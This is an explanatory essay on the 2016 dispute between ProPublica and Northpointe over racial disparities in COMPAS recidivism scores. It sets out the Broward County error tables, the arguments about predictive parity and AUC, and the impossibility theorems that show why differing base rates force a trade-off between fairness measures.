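# Northpointe's rebuttal to ProPublica's COMPAS analysis, and ProPublica's reply

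## COMPAS, the Broward County data and ProPublica's findings

COMPAS is commercial software that courts, jails and probation departments in the United States use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. In May 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, reported that COMPAS scores were biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold the software, disputed this in July, and ProPublica replied later that month. Both sides used the same records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and they largely agreed on the numbers, but error rates can be calculated from the same table in two ways. ProPublica looked at defendants who were not charged again and calculated the share who had been labeled "higher risk", which was much higher for black defendants. Northpointe looked at defendants labeled "higher risk" and calculated the share who were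 not charged again, which was slightly higher for white defendants.

### The score and its seller

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the article that started the dispute, reports that Tim Brennan, then a professor of statistics at the University of Colorado, founded Northpointe in 1989 with Dave Wells, who ran a corrections program in Michigan. Brennan wanted to improve on an older Canadian score, the Level of Service Inventory. They sold Northpointe in 2011 to Constellation Software, a conglomerate based in Toronto. According to equivant's *Let's Connect the Dots*, Northpointe and two other companies took the brand name equivant on January 9, 2017, so later literature uses either name for the seller of COMPAS. The old name still appears in contracts, such as the Judicial Council of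 California's *Standard Amendment Coversheet*, effective November 2025, which uses "Northpointe Inc. d/b/a equivant".

The scores come from 137 questions, which either the defendant answers or staff fill in from criminal records. None of the questions is about race. They include whether a parent ever went to jail, how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, and whether the defendant thinks it is acceptable for a hungry person to steal. Brennan told Angwin and colleagues that it was hard to build a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out reduces accuracy. The method for turning the answers into a score is a trade secret. The day before the article appeared, Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of the formula but not the specific calculations.

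Each defendant assessed before trial got at least three scores, for the risks of recidivism (re-offending), violence and failing to appear in court. Each score runs from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labeled "Low", 5 to 7 "Medium" and 8 to 10 "High". The scores are deciles, so a 7 shows where the defendant ranks against a comparison population, not a 70 percent chance of the outcome. In a 2016 episode of the podcast Data Stories, *Machine Bias with Jeff Larson*, Larson, of ProPublica, complained that a judge sees a category without the uncertainty behind it.

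Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release and whom to hold before trial. As Larson described it, someone who is arrested spends the night in jail, answers the questions in the morning and then goes to a hearing that decides whether he goes home or stays in jail, perhaps for months. A local judge told the reporters that he considered the score but could not say exactly how. The county's public defenders did not know how the scores worked. Larson also said in that interview that the county was using COMPAS "sort of to estimate how much of a flight risk you are". That is a little awkward for the analysis, because ProPublica left out the score built for that purpose, which is the one for failure to appear, and tested the other two.

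### How ProPublica got the records

Larson was ProPublica's data editor and did statistical analysis for a living. He is the first-named author of the methodology that ProPublica published alongside *Machine Bias*, and he spent about a year on the project. He had expected the score to separate re-offenders from the rest very well. Julia Angwin, the article's first author, was a senior reporter. The article also credits Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner, whom the COMPAS entry in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists as a contributing researcher and a senior reporting fellow, respectively. Larson, later managing editor of *The Markup*, a newsroom that Angwin led, said in that role that none of them could have done such stories alone.

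ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores through a public records request to the Broward County Sheriff's Office. Larson recalled that the county first asked for $11,000, then lowered the fee to $1,000 after ProPublica found a lawyer. According to ProPublica's methodology, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the sheriff's office provided scores for all 18,610 people it had scored in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica dropped those scored at parole, probation or other stages, which left 11,757 people scored before trial.

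ProPublica needed to know what each person did after being scored, but the county could not supply criminal histories in a form that could be matched to the scores. The team therefore downloaded around 80,000 criminal records, running up to April 1, 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Researchers at Florida State University had used the same technique in a 2010 validation study of COMPAS in Broward. The technique fails when a clerk mistypes a name or date of birth, so ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found wrong matches in 3.75 percent of them, or 15 people. Larson said he had personally looked at about 2,000 cases. The team also collected jail and prison records, and it used the sheriff's classification of race.

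ProPublica then had to define re-offending. It took its two-year window from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which describes the score as a prediction of "a new misdemeanor or felony offense within two years". ProPublica counted a new arrest or charge within two years of the score, for something the person allegedly did after the original offense. It excluded traffic tickets, some breaches of municipal ordinances and arrests for missing a court date, but included driving with an expired license. New charges are an imperfect measure of new crimes, because some people who commit crimes are never caught and the police charge some people who did nothing. Both sides nonetheless wrote of "recidivism" as though the records measured it directly.

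For its error tables, ProPublica meant to keep everyone with at least two years of follow-up. The resulting dataset had 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were black and 2,454 white. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing mistake in this step. The counts below are the uncorrected ones the two sides argued over in 2016.

### The two tables

ProPublica merged the Medium and High bands into one "higher risk" category, so anyone with a score of 5 or more falls on the right-hand side. Northpointe objected to that cut point. The row and column totals are sums of the published counts.

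**Black defendants**

| | Low | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not re-offend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Re-offended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| Total | 1,522 | 2,174 | 3,696 |

**White defendants**

| | Low | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not re-offend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| Re-offended | 461 | 505 | 966 |
| Total | 1,600 | 854 | 2,454 |

Nearly everything in the dispute depends on five figures calculated from these counts. The base rate is the share of a group that re-offended, regardless of their scores. The other four describe how the labels compare with the outcomes.

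| Measure | What it is a share of | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Re-offenders, out of the whole group | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51% | 966 / 2,454 = 39% |
| False positive rate | Labelled higher risk, out of those who did not re-offend | 805 / 1,795 = 45% | 349 / 1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | Labelled low, out of those who re-offended | 532 / 1,901 = 28% | 461 / 966 = 48% |
| Positive predictive value | Re-offenders, out of those labelled higher risk | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63% | 505 / 854 = 59% |
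| Negative predictive value | Did not re-offend, out of those labelled low | 990 / 1,522 = 65% | 1,139 / 1,600 = 71% |

The score put 805 black defendants at higher risk who then picked up no new charge. Nobody disputes that count or that these were mistakes. They make up 45 percent of the 1,795 black defendants who did not re-offend and 37 percent of the 2,174 black defendants marked higher risk. For white defendants, the 349 mistakes make up 23 percent of those who did not re-offend and 41 percent of those marked higher risk. The share of mistakes is therefore 22 points higher for black defendants among those who did not re-offend, but 4 points higher for white defendants among those marked higher risk.

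The low scores show a similar pattern. Among defendants who re-offended, 48 percent of white defendants had received low scores, compared with 28 percent of black defendants. But among defendants with low scores, black defendants re-offended somewhat more often than white defendants, 35 percent compared with 29 percent.

ProPublica itself mixed up the two denominators in its general reply to Northpointe. After correctly giving the figures as 805 out of 1,795 and 349 out of 1,488, it wrote that 45 percent of black "higher risk defendants were misclassified". That percentage is the share of black defendants who were labelled higher risk among those who did not re-offend. Among black defendants labelled higher risk, 37 percent were misclassified. Northpointe preferred to divide by label because someone using the score knows the label but cannot yet know the outcome. ProPublica divided by outcome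 because it took the perspective of a defendant whom the score had wrongly labelled.

### What ProPublica reported on May 23, 2016

*Machine Bias* carried a subtitle describing software used across the country to predict future criminals as "biased against blacks". It begins with two people arrested for petty theft. Brisha Borden, who is black and was 18, had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend; her record consisted of juvenile misdemeanors. Vernon Prater, who is white and was 41, had shoplifted tools and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS rated Borden high risk and Prater low risk. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was serving eight years for a warehouse break-in. Any score that errs this often will produce some pairs like this, so one pair proves little, and the article's argument depends mainly on the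 counts.

ProPublica's central finding was a racial gap in error rates. The false positive rate was 45 percent for black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants, while the false negative rate was 28 percent for black defendants and 48 percent for white defendants. Angwin and colleagues added that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score even after adjusting for criminal history, later re-offending, age and gender. They also called the separate score for violence "remarkably unreliable" because only 20 percent of the people it marked as likely to commit a violent crime were later charged with one. The racial gap in that score was, if anything, proportionally wider. Among defendants with no later violent charge, 38 percent of black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants had been rated higher risk.

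ProPublica published the figures that Northpointe would rely on. The article said that the software was wrong about equally often for both groups, "but in very different ways", and the methodology gave the positive predictive values, 63 percent for black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants. But ProPublica described these values too loosely, as how often the algorithm "correctly predicted recidivism", which a reader could easily take for the share of all defendants labelled correctly. That share, which also counts correct low-risk labels, works out at 64 percent for black defendants and 67 percent for white defendants.

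### The order of the documents

Before *Machine Bias* was published, Northpointe disputed ProPublica's results and the claims based on them in a letter that the article quotes. The company responded in full in a technical report dated July 8, 2016, *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity*, by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan. equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the web page that introduces the report, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias and attributes it to statistical and technical errors.

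ProPublica replied with two pieces. Angwin and Larson's general reply was published on July 29, 2016, according to a footnote in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers each of the company's allegations in a paragraph or two. The two pieces were most likely published together, since they refer to each other and appear side by side in ProPublica's *July 2016 Archive* (2016).

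All three authors of Northpointe's report worked for the company, which sold the score, and Brennan had helped to found it. Angwin and colleagues cite a 2013 review of 19 risk assessment tools by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh, which found that each tool had been tested in few studies, often run by its own developers. Brennan was also an author of Northpointe's 2009 validation study, which compared how accurately the score predicted for black and white men but not how often each group was wrongly labelled higher risk. ProPublica had a prominent story to defend, and it disclosed that one of its funders, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, had developed a different risk tool. We can't tell from these interests who was right about the statistics. ProPublica put the records and its code online as *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*, and Northpointe's authors ran their own tests on the same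 files.

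## Northpointe's two tests: equal predictive values and equal ranking ability

Northpointe responded to the gap in error rates by arguing that ProPublica had compared the wrong figures. In their July 2016 report, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan proposed two other tests and found that COMPAS passed both. Predictive parity requires similar predictive values across groups, so that a label means about the same thing in each group. Accuracy equity requires the score to rank re-offenders above non-re-offenders equally well in each group. On this basis, equivant still describes the scales as "equally accurate for blacks and whites".

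### The argument for predictive parity

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. A person using COMPAS knows a defendant's label but not whether he will re-offend.
2. False positive and false negative rates are shares of people whose outcomes are already known, so they cannot guide that person. Predictive values are shares of people with a given label, so they can.
3. The predictive values are similar for black and white defendants.
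4. So the score is unbiased.

Northpointe called the error rates ProPublica compared "Model Errors". It used the term "Target Population Errors" for the percentage of people with each risk label whose label proved wrong, which is 100 percent minus that label's predictive value.

Premise 1 is plainly true, and premise 2 is right about the person making the decision. A judge looking at a score of 7 wants to know how often people with that score are arrested again, and he can't learn that from a false positive rate. Outside the company, Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues also supported premise 2, arguing in The Washington Post (2016) that a 7 should mean the same for a black defendant as for a white one. They imagined a county that evened out the error rates by giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky black defendants, and thought this would violate equal treatment. But they did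 not fully accept Northpointe's conclusion, because they refused to dismiss ProPublica's findings.

Northpointe's conclusion that the score is "unbiased" depends on a further premise, that similar predictive values are enough to rule out bias. A measure can help a judge decide one case without showing whether the score treats two groups fairly over thousands of cases, and anyone studying group fairness two years later does have the outcomes. In *Debating Algorithmic Fairness*, a legal and statistical study of the dispute, Hamilton (2019) found that the company offered little outside support for ranking its preferred measures above ProPublica's. She also searched earlier public documents by Northpointe's scientists and found neither "model error" nor "target population error" in them.

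Her most damaging finding is that the company's 2017 guide for practitioners, published after the dispute, reported similar false positive and false negative rates across groups in a California county and presented this as "evidence of model error fairness". If similar error rates are evidence that a score is fair, very unequal ones would seem to be evidence against it.

### How close the predictive values are

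Premise 3 is a claim about numbers. With a cut point of 5, these are the predictive values for the general score and the violence score:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Any new charge, of those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| No new charge, of those labelled low | 65% | 71% |
| New violent charge, of those labelled higher risk for violence | 21% | 17% |
| No new violent charge, of those labelled low for violence | 91% | 93% |

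The largest gap is 6 points, compared with more than 20 points for the false positive rates. The general recidivism figures come from the uncorrected data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* later showed that the processing error affects predictive values much more than error rates.

Northpointe's own appendix shows that the negative predictive values were similar but not equal. It gives their white-to-black ratio as 1.09, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.15. The interval excludes 1.00, the ratio for equal values, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. The evidence for a gap in the positive predictive values is weaker, because the published counts give a white-to-black ratio of 0.94, with an interval from 0.88 to just above 1.00.

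Northpointe nonetheless found no difference in performance, because it judged the two predictive values jointly. Under its rule, the score performs better for one group only if both values are higher for that group. The positive predictive value was higher for black defendants and the negative predictive value was higher for white defendants, so the score did not perform better for either group.

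This rule is reasonable for choosing between two medical tests, where a gain on one measure and a loss on the other leaves no clear winner, but it is far too easy to pass as a test of parity. Two gaps in opposite directions satisfy it however large they are, and such gaps are likely here because a higher base rate tends to raise the positive predictive value and lower the negative one. Northpointe applied the same reasoning to ProPublica's error rates. A larger share of black re-offenders than white re-offenders got the higher-risk label (72 percent against 52), but so did a larger share of black defendants who did not re-offend, and Northpointe called this comparison "inconclusive". The comparison will nearly always give that result when one group gets higher scores overall.

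Hamilton tested a smaller sample of 5,278 black and white defendants and found both gaps in predictive values statistically significant. She faulted Northpointe for not telling readers this, but she overlooked the intervals in its appendix. She also took the gap in negative predictive values as a sign of disparate impact on black defendants, which seems backwards. Black defendants with low scores were charged again more often than white defendants with low scores, so the low label was, if anything, lenient toward them. Her regression later in the article also indicates a bias that "advantages blacks".

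So strict parity fails, but in a direction that gives ProPublica no help. The looser claim, that a label carries roughly the same risk for both races, holds up fairly well, and better at the top of the scale than at the bottom. The evidence comes from Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to ProPublica that appeared in the journal *Federal Probation* in September 2016. They kept the three bands separate and calculated the share of each that was arrested again:

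| Band | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

### The row labels in ProPublica's table

Northpointe also accused ProPublica of presenting one kind of error as the other. The charge concerned a small table in *Machine Bias*. Its first row, "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", gave 23.5 percent for white defendants and 44.9 percent for African Americans. These are false positive rates, correctly calculated. But the row label never says what the percentages are shares of, and it allows at least three readings:

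| "Labeled higher risk, but didn't re-offend", as a share of | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Those who did not re-offend (the figures printed) | 45% | 23% |
| Those labelled higher risk | 37% | 41% |
| All defendants in the group | 22% | 14% |

A reader who starts from the first words of the label will probably take the second reading, on which white defendants have the higher figure. The table's other row, "Labeled Lower Risk, Yet Did Re-Offend", is ambiguous in the same way. ProPublica printed 47.7 percent for white defendants and 28.0 for African Americans, but among people labelled low risk, 29 percent of white defendants and 35 percent of black defendants re-offended, which again reverses the order. The caption doesn't settle which reading is meant. Angwin and colleagues wrote that black defendants were almost twice as likely to be "labeled a higher risk but not actually re-offend".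 Taken literally, that is the third reading, on which the ratio is about one and a half.

ProPublica began its answer in the technical response with "Not so". Northpointe was describing predictive values, it explained, whereas ProPublica had reported true and false positive rates. That is correct about the numbers and beside the point about the label. (In its very next answer ProPublica wrote that it "did not report" comparisons of those same rates, presumably meaning the joint comparison that Northpointe had called inconclusive.)

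ProPublica's denial is hard to accept because its general reply presented the 45 percent as a share of black "higher risk defendants". It made the same mistake with the 23 percent it gave for "comparably scored" white defendants, where the correct figure was 41 percent. It also described the 1,488 white defendants as "categorized as higher risk", but these were all the white defendants who did not re-offend, and only 349 of them had that label. Northpointe had complained of this same confusion. The methodology is more careful and compares "black defendants who did not recidivate" with their white counterparts, so the error is in how ProPublica explained the finding to general readers, and the disparity itself stands.

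### The violent-crime score and its base rate

Northpointe also objected to the article's complaint that "only 20 percent" of the violence predictions came true, because the complaint ignored the base rate. In that dataset, 11 percent of the defendants (736 of 6,454) had a new violent charge within two years, and when an outcome is that rare, most of the positive predictions from even an informative test will be wrong.

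The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A label's likelihood ratio is the share of re-offenders who received it divided by the share of non-re-offenders who received it. Multiplying the odds of re-offending in the whole group by this ratio gives the odds among those with the label:

odds among those labelled higher risk = odds in the whole group × likelihood ratio

For violent crime, 53 percent of defendants who re-offended and 28 percent of those who did not got the higher-risk label, a ratio of 1.89. The odds of re-offending before labelling were 736 to 5,718, or 0.13. Multiplying by 1.89 gives odds of 0.24 for those with the label, a probability of 20 percent. For crime of any kind, the ratio was 1.94 and the starting odds were 0.82, which gives odds of 1.59, a probability of 61 percent. The two labels were therefore almost equally informative. If violent charges had been as common as charges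 in general, the violence label would also have been right about 61 percent of the time. Northpointe was correct that the low percentage for violent crime does not show that the test is bad.

But 20 percent is a positive predictive value, the kind of figure Northpointe said an assessor needs. A judge who sees someone marked as a higher risk for violence should know that four out of five such people had no violent charge in the next two years. The figure is low partly because ProPublica counted Medium scores as predictions of violence. Flores and colleagues found that 45 percent of people rated High were arrested for a violent offense, though in a smaller sample where the base rate was 17 percent.

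ProPublica never answered this complaint. In its technical response, it discussed base rates only in relation to race and did not mention the 20 percent figure. On race, it replied that its regression had adjusted for re-offending and that it had calculated likelihood ratios, which do not depend on the base rate. The ratio for the general score was higher for white defendants (2.23) than for black defendants (1.61). ProPublica concluded from this that a white defendant with a higher score "is more likely to recidivate" than a black defendant who also has a higher score.

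That is false, as the predictive values in ProPublica's own methodology show. A higher ratio means that the label raises the odds of reoffending by a larger factor, but white defendants started from lower odds. Multiplying their odds of 0.65 by 2.23 gives 1.45, or a probability of 59 percent. For black defendants, multiplying odds of 1.06 by 1.61 gives 1.71, or 63 percent. ProPublica therefore neglected the base rate, although it denied doing so.

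### Accuracy equity and the AUC

Northpointe's other test compared the area under the curve (AUC) for white and black defendants. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who re-offended has a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not, with a tie counted as half. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Northpointe reported an AUC of 0.693 for white defendants and 0.692 for black defendants. The p-value was 0.924, meaning that if there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 92 percent of the time.

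Other analyses of the Broward data gave similar results. Flores and colleagues got 0.69 for white and 0.70 for black defendants, with no significant difference. Before Northpointe's report came out, ProPublica had itself reported nearly equal values on a related measure, the concordance index, which also accounts for when people re-offend. The index was 62.5 percent for white defendants and 62.3 percent for black defendants. Those numbers are lower partly because ProPublica calculated them from the three bands rather than the ten scores. For all defendants together, using the ten scores raised the index from 63.6 to 66.4 percent.

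COMPAS ranked defendants of both races equally well, but its AUC for each fell just short of satisfactory under a rule of thumb that Northpointe cited in its 2009 validation study. Under that rule, an AUC of 0.70 or more is satisfactory and one between 0.60 and 0.70 is low to moderate.

A more basic limit, which Northpointe admitted in its report, is that the AUC measures how well a score ranks people, not how accurate its predictions are. Each group's AUC compares defendants only with others of the same race. Suppose someone added two points to every black defendant's score and let the scale run up to 12. The order within the group would not change, and neither would its AUC, but many more black defendants would be labelled "higher risk". Accuracy equity cannot detect this shift, but predictive parity can, because the extra people labelled higher risk would re-offend less often than those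 already labelled, which would lower the positive predictive value.

The average scores in Hamilton's sample give an idea of what the AUC leaves out:

| Average score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Re-offended | 6.24 | 4.72 |
| Did not re-offend | 4.22 | 2.94 |

Within each race, re-offenders score about two points higher on average than the others, which fits with similar AUCs. But black defendants average more than a point higher than white defendants, whether or not they re-offended. This shows how two groups can have the same AUC and very different false positive rates. The averages don't prove bias by themselves, since more of the black defendants may have had criminal records or other traits that go with higher risk.

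Hamilton saw a contradiction in Northpointe's use of the AUC. The measure is derived entirely from true and false positive rates, which Northpointe had dismissed as useless to practitioners, and like them it is calculated from known outcomes. Northpointe has a partial defense, because the AUC summarizes those rates over every cut point and so does not depend on the choice of one. But premise 2 of the argument for predictive parity rules out all figures calculated from known outcomes, so if it rules out ProPublica's comparison, it also rules out accuracy equity.

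Northpointe also alleged that ProPublica had misdefined the concordance index as "percent accuracy". ProPublica replied that its methodology never uses that term, and that Northpointe's own validation study called the index a measure of "predictive accuracy". Even if both replies are true, the article is still open to criticism. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin and colleagues wrote that the validation study had found "an accuracy rate of 68 percent". According to ProPublica's methodology, that 68 percent was a concordance figure. A general reader would think the score was right about 68 people in 100, but the figure means that the score ranked 68 of every 100 pairs of people in the right order.

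### Did smoothing hide a difference?

The curve in "area under the curve" is the ROC curve. For each possible cut point, it plots the share of re-offenders at or above that score (the true positive rate) against the share of non-re-offenders at or above it (the false positive rate). Northpointe printed one curve for each race, and the two lay almost on top of each other. ProPublica objected that Northpointe had smoothed them. Smoothing suits a continuous measure, but COMPAS scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10. ProPublica said that unsmoothed curves were "clearly showing differences" between the races, but did not say how large the differences were.

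The objection to the method is fair, but Northpointe had also published the unsmoothed points, in Tables A.1 and A.2 of its report. One can therefore look for places where the two groups have about the same false positive rate and compare how many re-offenders the score catches there:

| | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants, cut point of 5 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Black defendants, a higher cut point | 0.25 | 0.51 |
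| Black defendants, cut point of 5 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

In the first two rows the score does very slightly worse for black defendants, with a few more false alarms and a few fewer re-offenders caught. The unsmoothed curves do differ, but a gap of a point or two cannot account for one of 22 points. Most of the disparity ProPublica reported comes from where the cut point falls on each curve. A cut point of 5 falls much further along the curve for black defendants, where the label applies to more re-offenders and also to more people who will not re-offend.

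Larson read the same tables as support for ProPublica. In August 2016, commenting on a reanalysis by the GitHub user abegong (2016), he pointed out that the tables show a higher false positive rate for black defendants at Northpointe's own cut point. He was right, and this is compatible with the near-match between the curves. Broward County used the same bands for everyone instead of choosing a separate cut point for each race to match the false positive rates, so the gap in those rates remains.

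## ProPublica's defence of comparing error rates

Northpointe's two tests did not eliminate the gap in false positive rates, and in its general reply ProPublica mostly argued that the gap matters. It considered the score from the perspective of a defendant who would not be arrested again. Such a defendant was about twice as likely to be labelled higher risk if he was black, and a judge could hold the label against him when deciding whether to release him.

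ProPublica quoted two academics in support. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, said that a score might be unbiased "from the perspective of the sentencer" but biased from the defendant's. Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, said that due process exists "to prevent people from being falsely accused". She objected that the error rate was about 40 percent and that it was "skewed against a subordinated group".

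Citron's comparison with a false accusation only partly fits. An accusation is a claim about what a person did, and it is either true or false. A score of 7 is a forecast, and if 60 percent of the people who get it are arrested again, the other 40 percent do not show that the forecast was wrong. But a person jailed because of a forecast loses as much as a person jailed on a false charge, and ProPublica wanted to count that loss.

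Northpointe answered that the gap in error rates is "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. ProPublica quoted this, paraphrased it as the claim that more black defendants will be classed as higher risk because more of them are arrested again, and replied, "That is true, but not the whole story." The paraphrase is weaker than the original, because Northpointe meant that the gap in error rates also follows from the difference between the groups. ProPublica's reply never addressed that point directly.

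### Did the score flag too many black defendants?

ProPublica noted that COMPAS put 59 percent of black defendants in the higher-risk category, although only 51 percent re-offended, and 35 percent of white defendants, although 39 percent re-offended. So there were "too many people" in the black higher-risk group and too few in the white one.

This comparison depends heavily on the cut point. With the same scores but a cut point of 6 instead of 5, COMPAS flags 49 percent of black defendants, slightly fewer than re-offended, and the share of white defendants it flags falls further below the 39 percent who re-offended.

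The same pattern would appear if the labels meant the same thing for both races. Across all defendants in ProPublica's data, 61 percent of those labelled higher risk re-offended, as did 31 percent of those labelled low. If those rates had held for both black and white defendants, and the score had still flagged 59 percent of black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants, then 49 percent of black defendants and 42 percent of white defendants would have re-offended. The score would still have flagged "too many" black defendants and "too few" white ones, by wider margins than it really did. Comparing the share flagged with the share who re-offended therefore can't distinguish a biased score from the unbiased one that Northpointe described.

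ProPublica's other supporting argument was that the likelihood ratio was higher for white defendants. This argument neglects the base rate, and it also fails because a difference between the ratios is not evidence of bias. When two groups start from different odds, a label can indicate the same risk in both only if its likelihood ratio is higher in the group with the lower odds. In Broward, equal predictive values would have required the white ratio to be 1.63 times the black ratio, but it was only 1.39 times as high.

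### Where to cut the scale

Northpointe complained that ProPublica had merged the Medium and High bands, which "has the effect of inflating the false positive rate". It also suggested that the deciles might come from different norm sets, the populations against which the software ranks people, and that this would move the cut point. ProPublica replied to the second complaint that it had used the Low, Medium and High labels that Northpointe had assigned to each defendant.

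ProPublica justified merging the bands by citing Northpointe's practitioner guide, which says that medium and high scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies" than low scores, since a low score suggests "little risk of general recidivism". This is decent but imperfect support, because supervision agencies deal with people on probation or parole, whereas Broward used the score mainly at pretrial hearings. Better evidence for pretrial use comes from *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016), which says that defendants scoring 5 or more are more likely to be detained before trial.

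ProPublica had also already tried the higher cut point. These are the results in its data when only High scores count as a prediction of re-offending:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, Medium and High | 45% | 23% |
| False positive rate, High only | 16% | 5% |
| Positive predictive value, High only | 72% | 71% |

Northpointe was right that the lower cut point raises the false positive rates, and ProPublica was wrong to answer "This is not correct". But ProPublica was right about the disparity, at least as a ratio, which grows from about two to about three at the higher cut point, although the gap in percentage points shrinks by roughly half. The last row deserves more attention than either side gave it, because black and white defendants with the label re-offend at almost exactly the same rate there, yet a black defendant who does not re-offend is still three times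 as likely to get the label as a white defendant who does not.

A High-only rule would also miss most re-offenders. The table implies that only about two in five black re-offenders and one in five white ones had a High score. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) cites estimates that a missed re-offender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm, and she thinks such a high cut point doesn't fit those estimates well. She found unequal error rates at every cut point, so Northpointe's complaint could change the size of the gap ProPublica found but not eliminate it.

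### Why different base rates force a gap

Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, also showed why the gap persists. She derived her formula by simple counting in a group of N people with base rate p.

1. The number who re-offend is pN. The score labels a share of them, 1 − FNR, as higher risk, where FNR is the false negative rate. That makes pN(1 − FNR) correct higher-risk labels.
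2. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of higher-risk labels that are correct. So for each correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones.
3. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who did not re-offend gives the false positive rate, FPR:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both, and any difference in base rates passes straight into the false positive rates. With a PPV of 0.61 and an FNR of 0.37 for everyone, close to the values for all Broward defendants together, the result is:

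| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate odds, p / (1 − p) | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| Wrong labels per correct one, (1 − PPV) / PPV | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Share of re-offenders flagged, 1 − FNR | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 26% |

The real false positive rates were 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants. So a label that was equally reliable for both races and missed the same share of re-offenders in each would have produced most of the gap ProPublica reported. The example does not divide the real gap into a part that suggests bias and a part that doesn't, because the real false negative rates were far apart and choosing different shared values for the example would change the result.

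Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ, a label with equal positive predictive values cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. One of the two can still be equalized, but lowering the black false positive rate to the white one while holding the predictive value at the white level of 59 percent would raise the false negative rate for black defendants from 28 to around 70 percent. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the label never produces a false positive.

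Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that are probabilities rather than labels. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 0.6, 60 percent re-offend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not re-offend have the same average score in both groups.
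- Balance for the positive class: people who do re-offend have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. If a score is calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of those who re-offend and y the average of those who do not. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − x). The balance conditions require both groups to have the same x and the same y. If their base rates differ, this is possible only when x is 1 and y is 0, meaning everyone who will re-offend scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

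Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only where the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Replacing the software with a judge would not avoid this limit, because the theorem covers any method of assigning risk. Even where base rates are equal, a useful score might not meet all three conditions, although a score that gives everyone the same number would.

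The theorems support Northpointe's claim that the gap is a "natural consequence" of equal predictive values when groups differ, but they do not show that the gap is harmless or that predictive parity is the condition to keep. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend any one condition. They called calibration "clearly crucial" but added that it may still be important to know when a score fails the other two.

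### "Bias" or unfairness?

In August 2016, before these papers appeared, Abe Gong asked Larson whether he was claiming that COMPAS was statistically biased against black people, or that it was unfair even if it was not statistically biased. Gong, who had posted a reanalysis on GitHub as abegong, defined statistical bias as predictions that are systematically too high or too low for a group. He thought a difference in false positive rates was neither necessary nor sufficient for bias.

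Larson answered, "You should take a closer look at our published articles." Gong replied that he had read each more than once, that ProPublica and Northpointe were "talking past each other", and that ProPublica had never defined "bias". The thread ends there.

Gong had mistakenly compared the violence score with general re-offending, as Larson noticed. But Gong's question was a good one, and Larson needed to answer it. In his first comment, Larson had written that the score "over predicts" black defendants' risk. That is a claim of statistical bias, which the predictive values contradict, whereas ProPublica could defend the claim of unfairness.

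On December 30, 2016, Angwin and Larson published *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. They reported that four groups of scholars, working separately, had found that no score could be equally predictive for both races and also have equal error rates for them. Kleinberg recalled that his group had started out hoping to fix the score. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist, had proposed with Moritz Hardt and Eric Price that error rates should be equal across groups. He said that otherwise one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty". Northpointe said it had no comment, and Broward officials said they had not changed how they used the scores.

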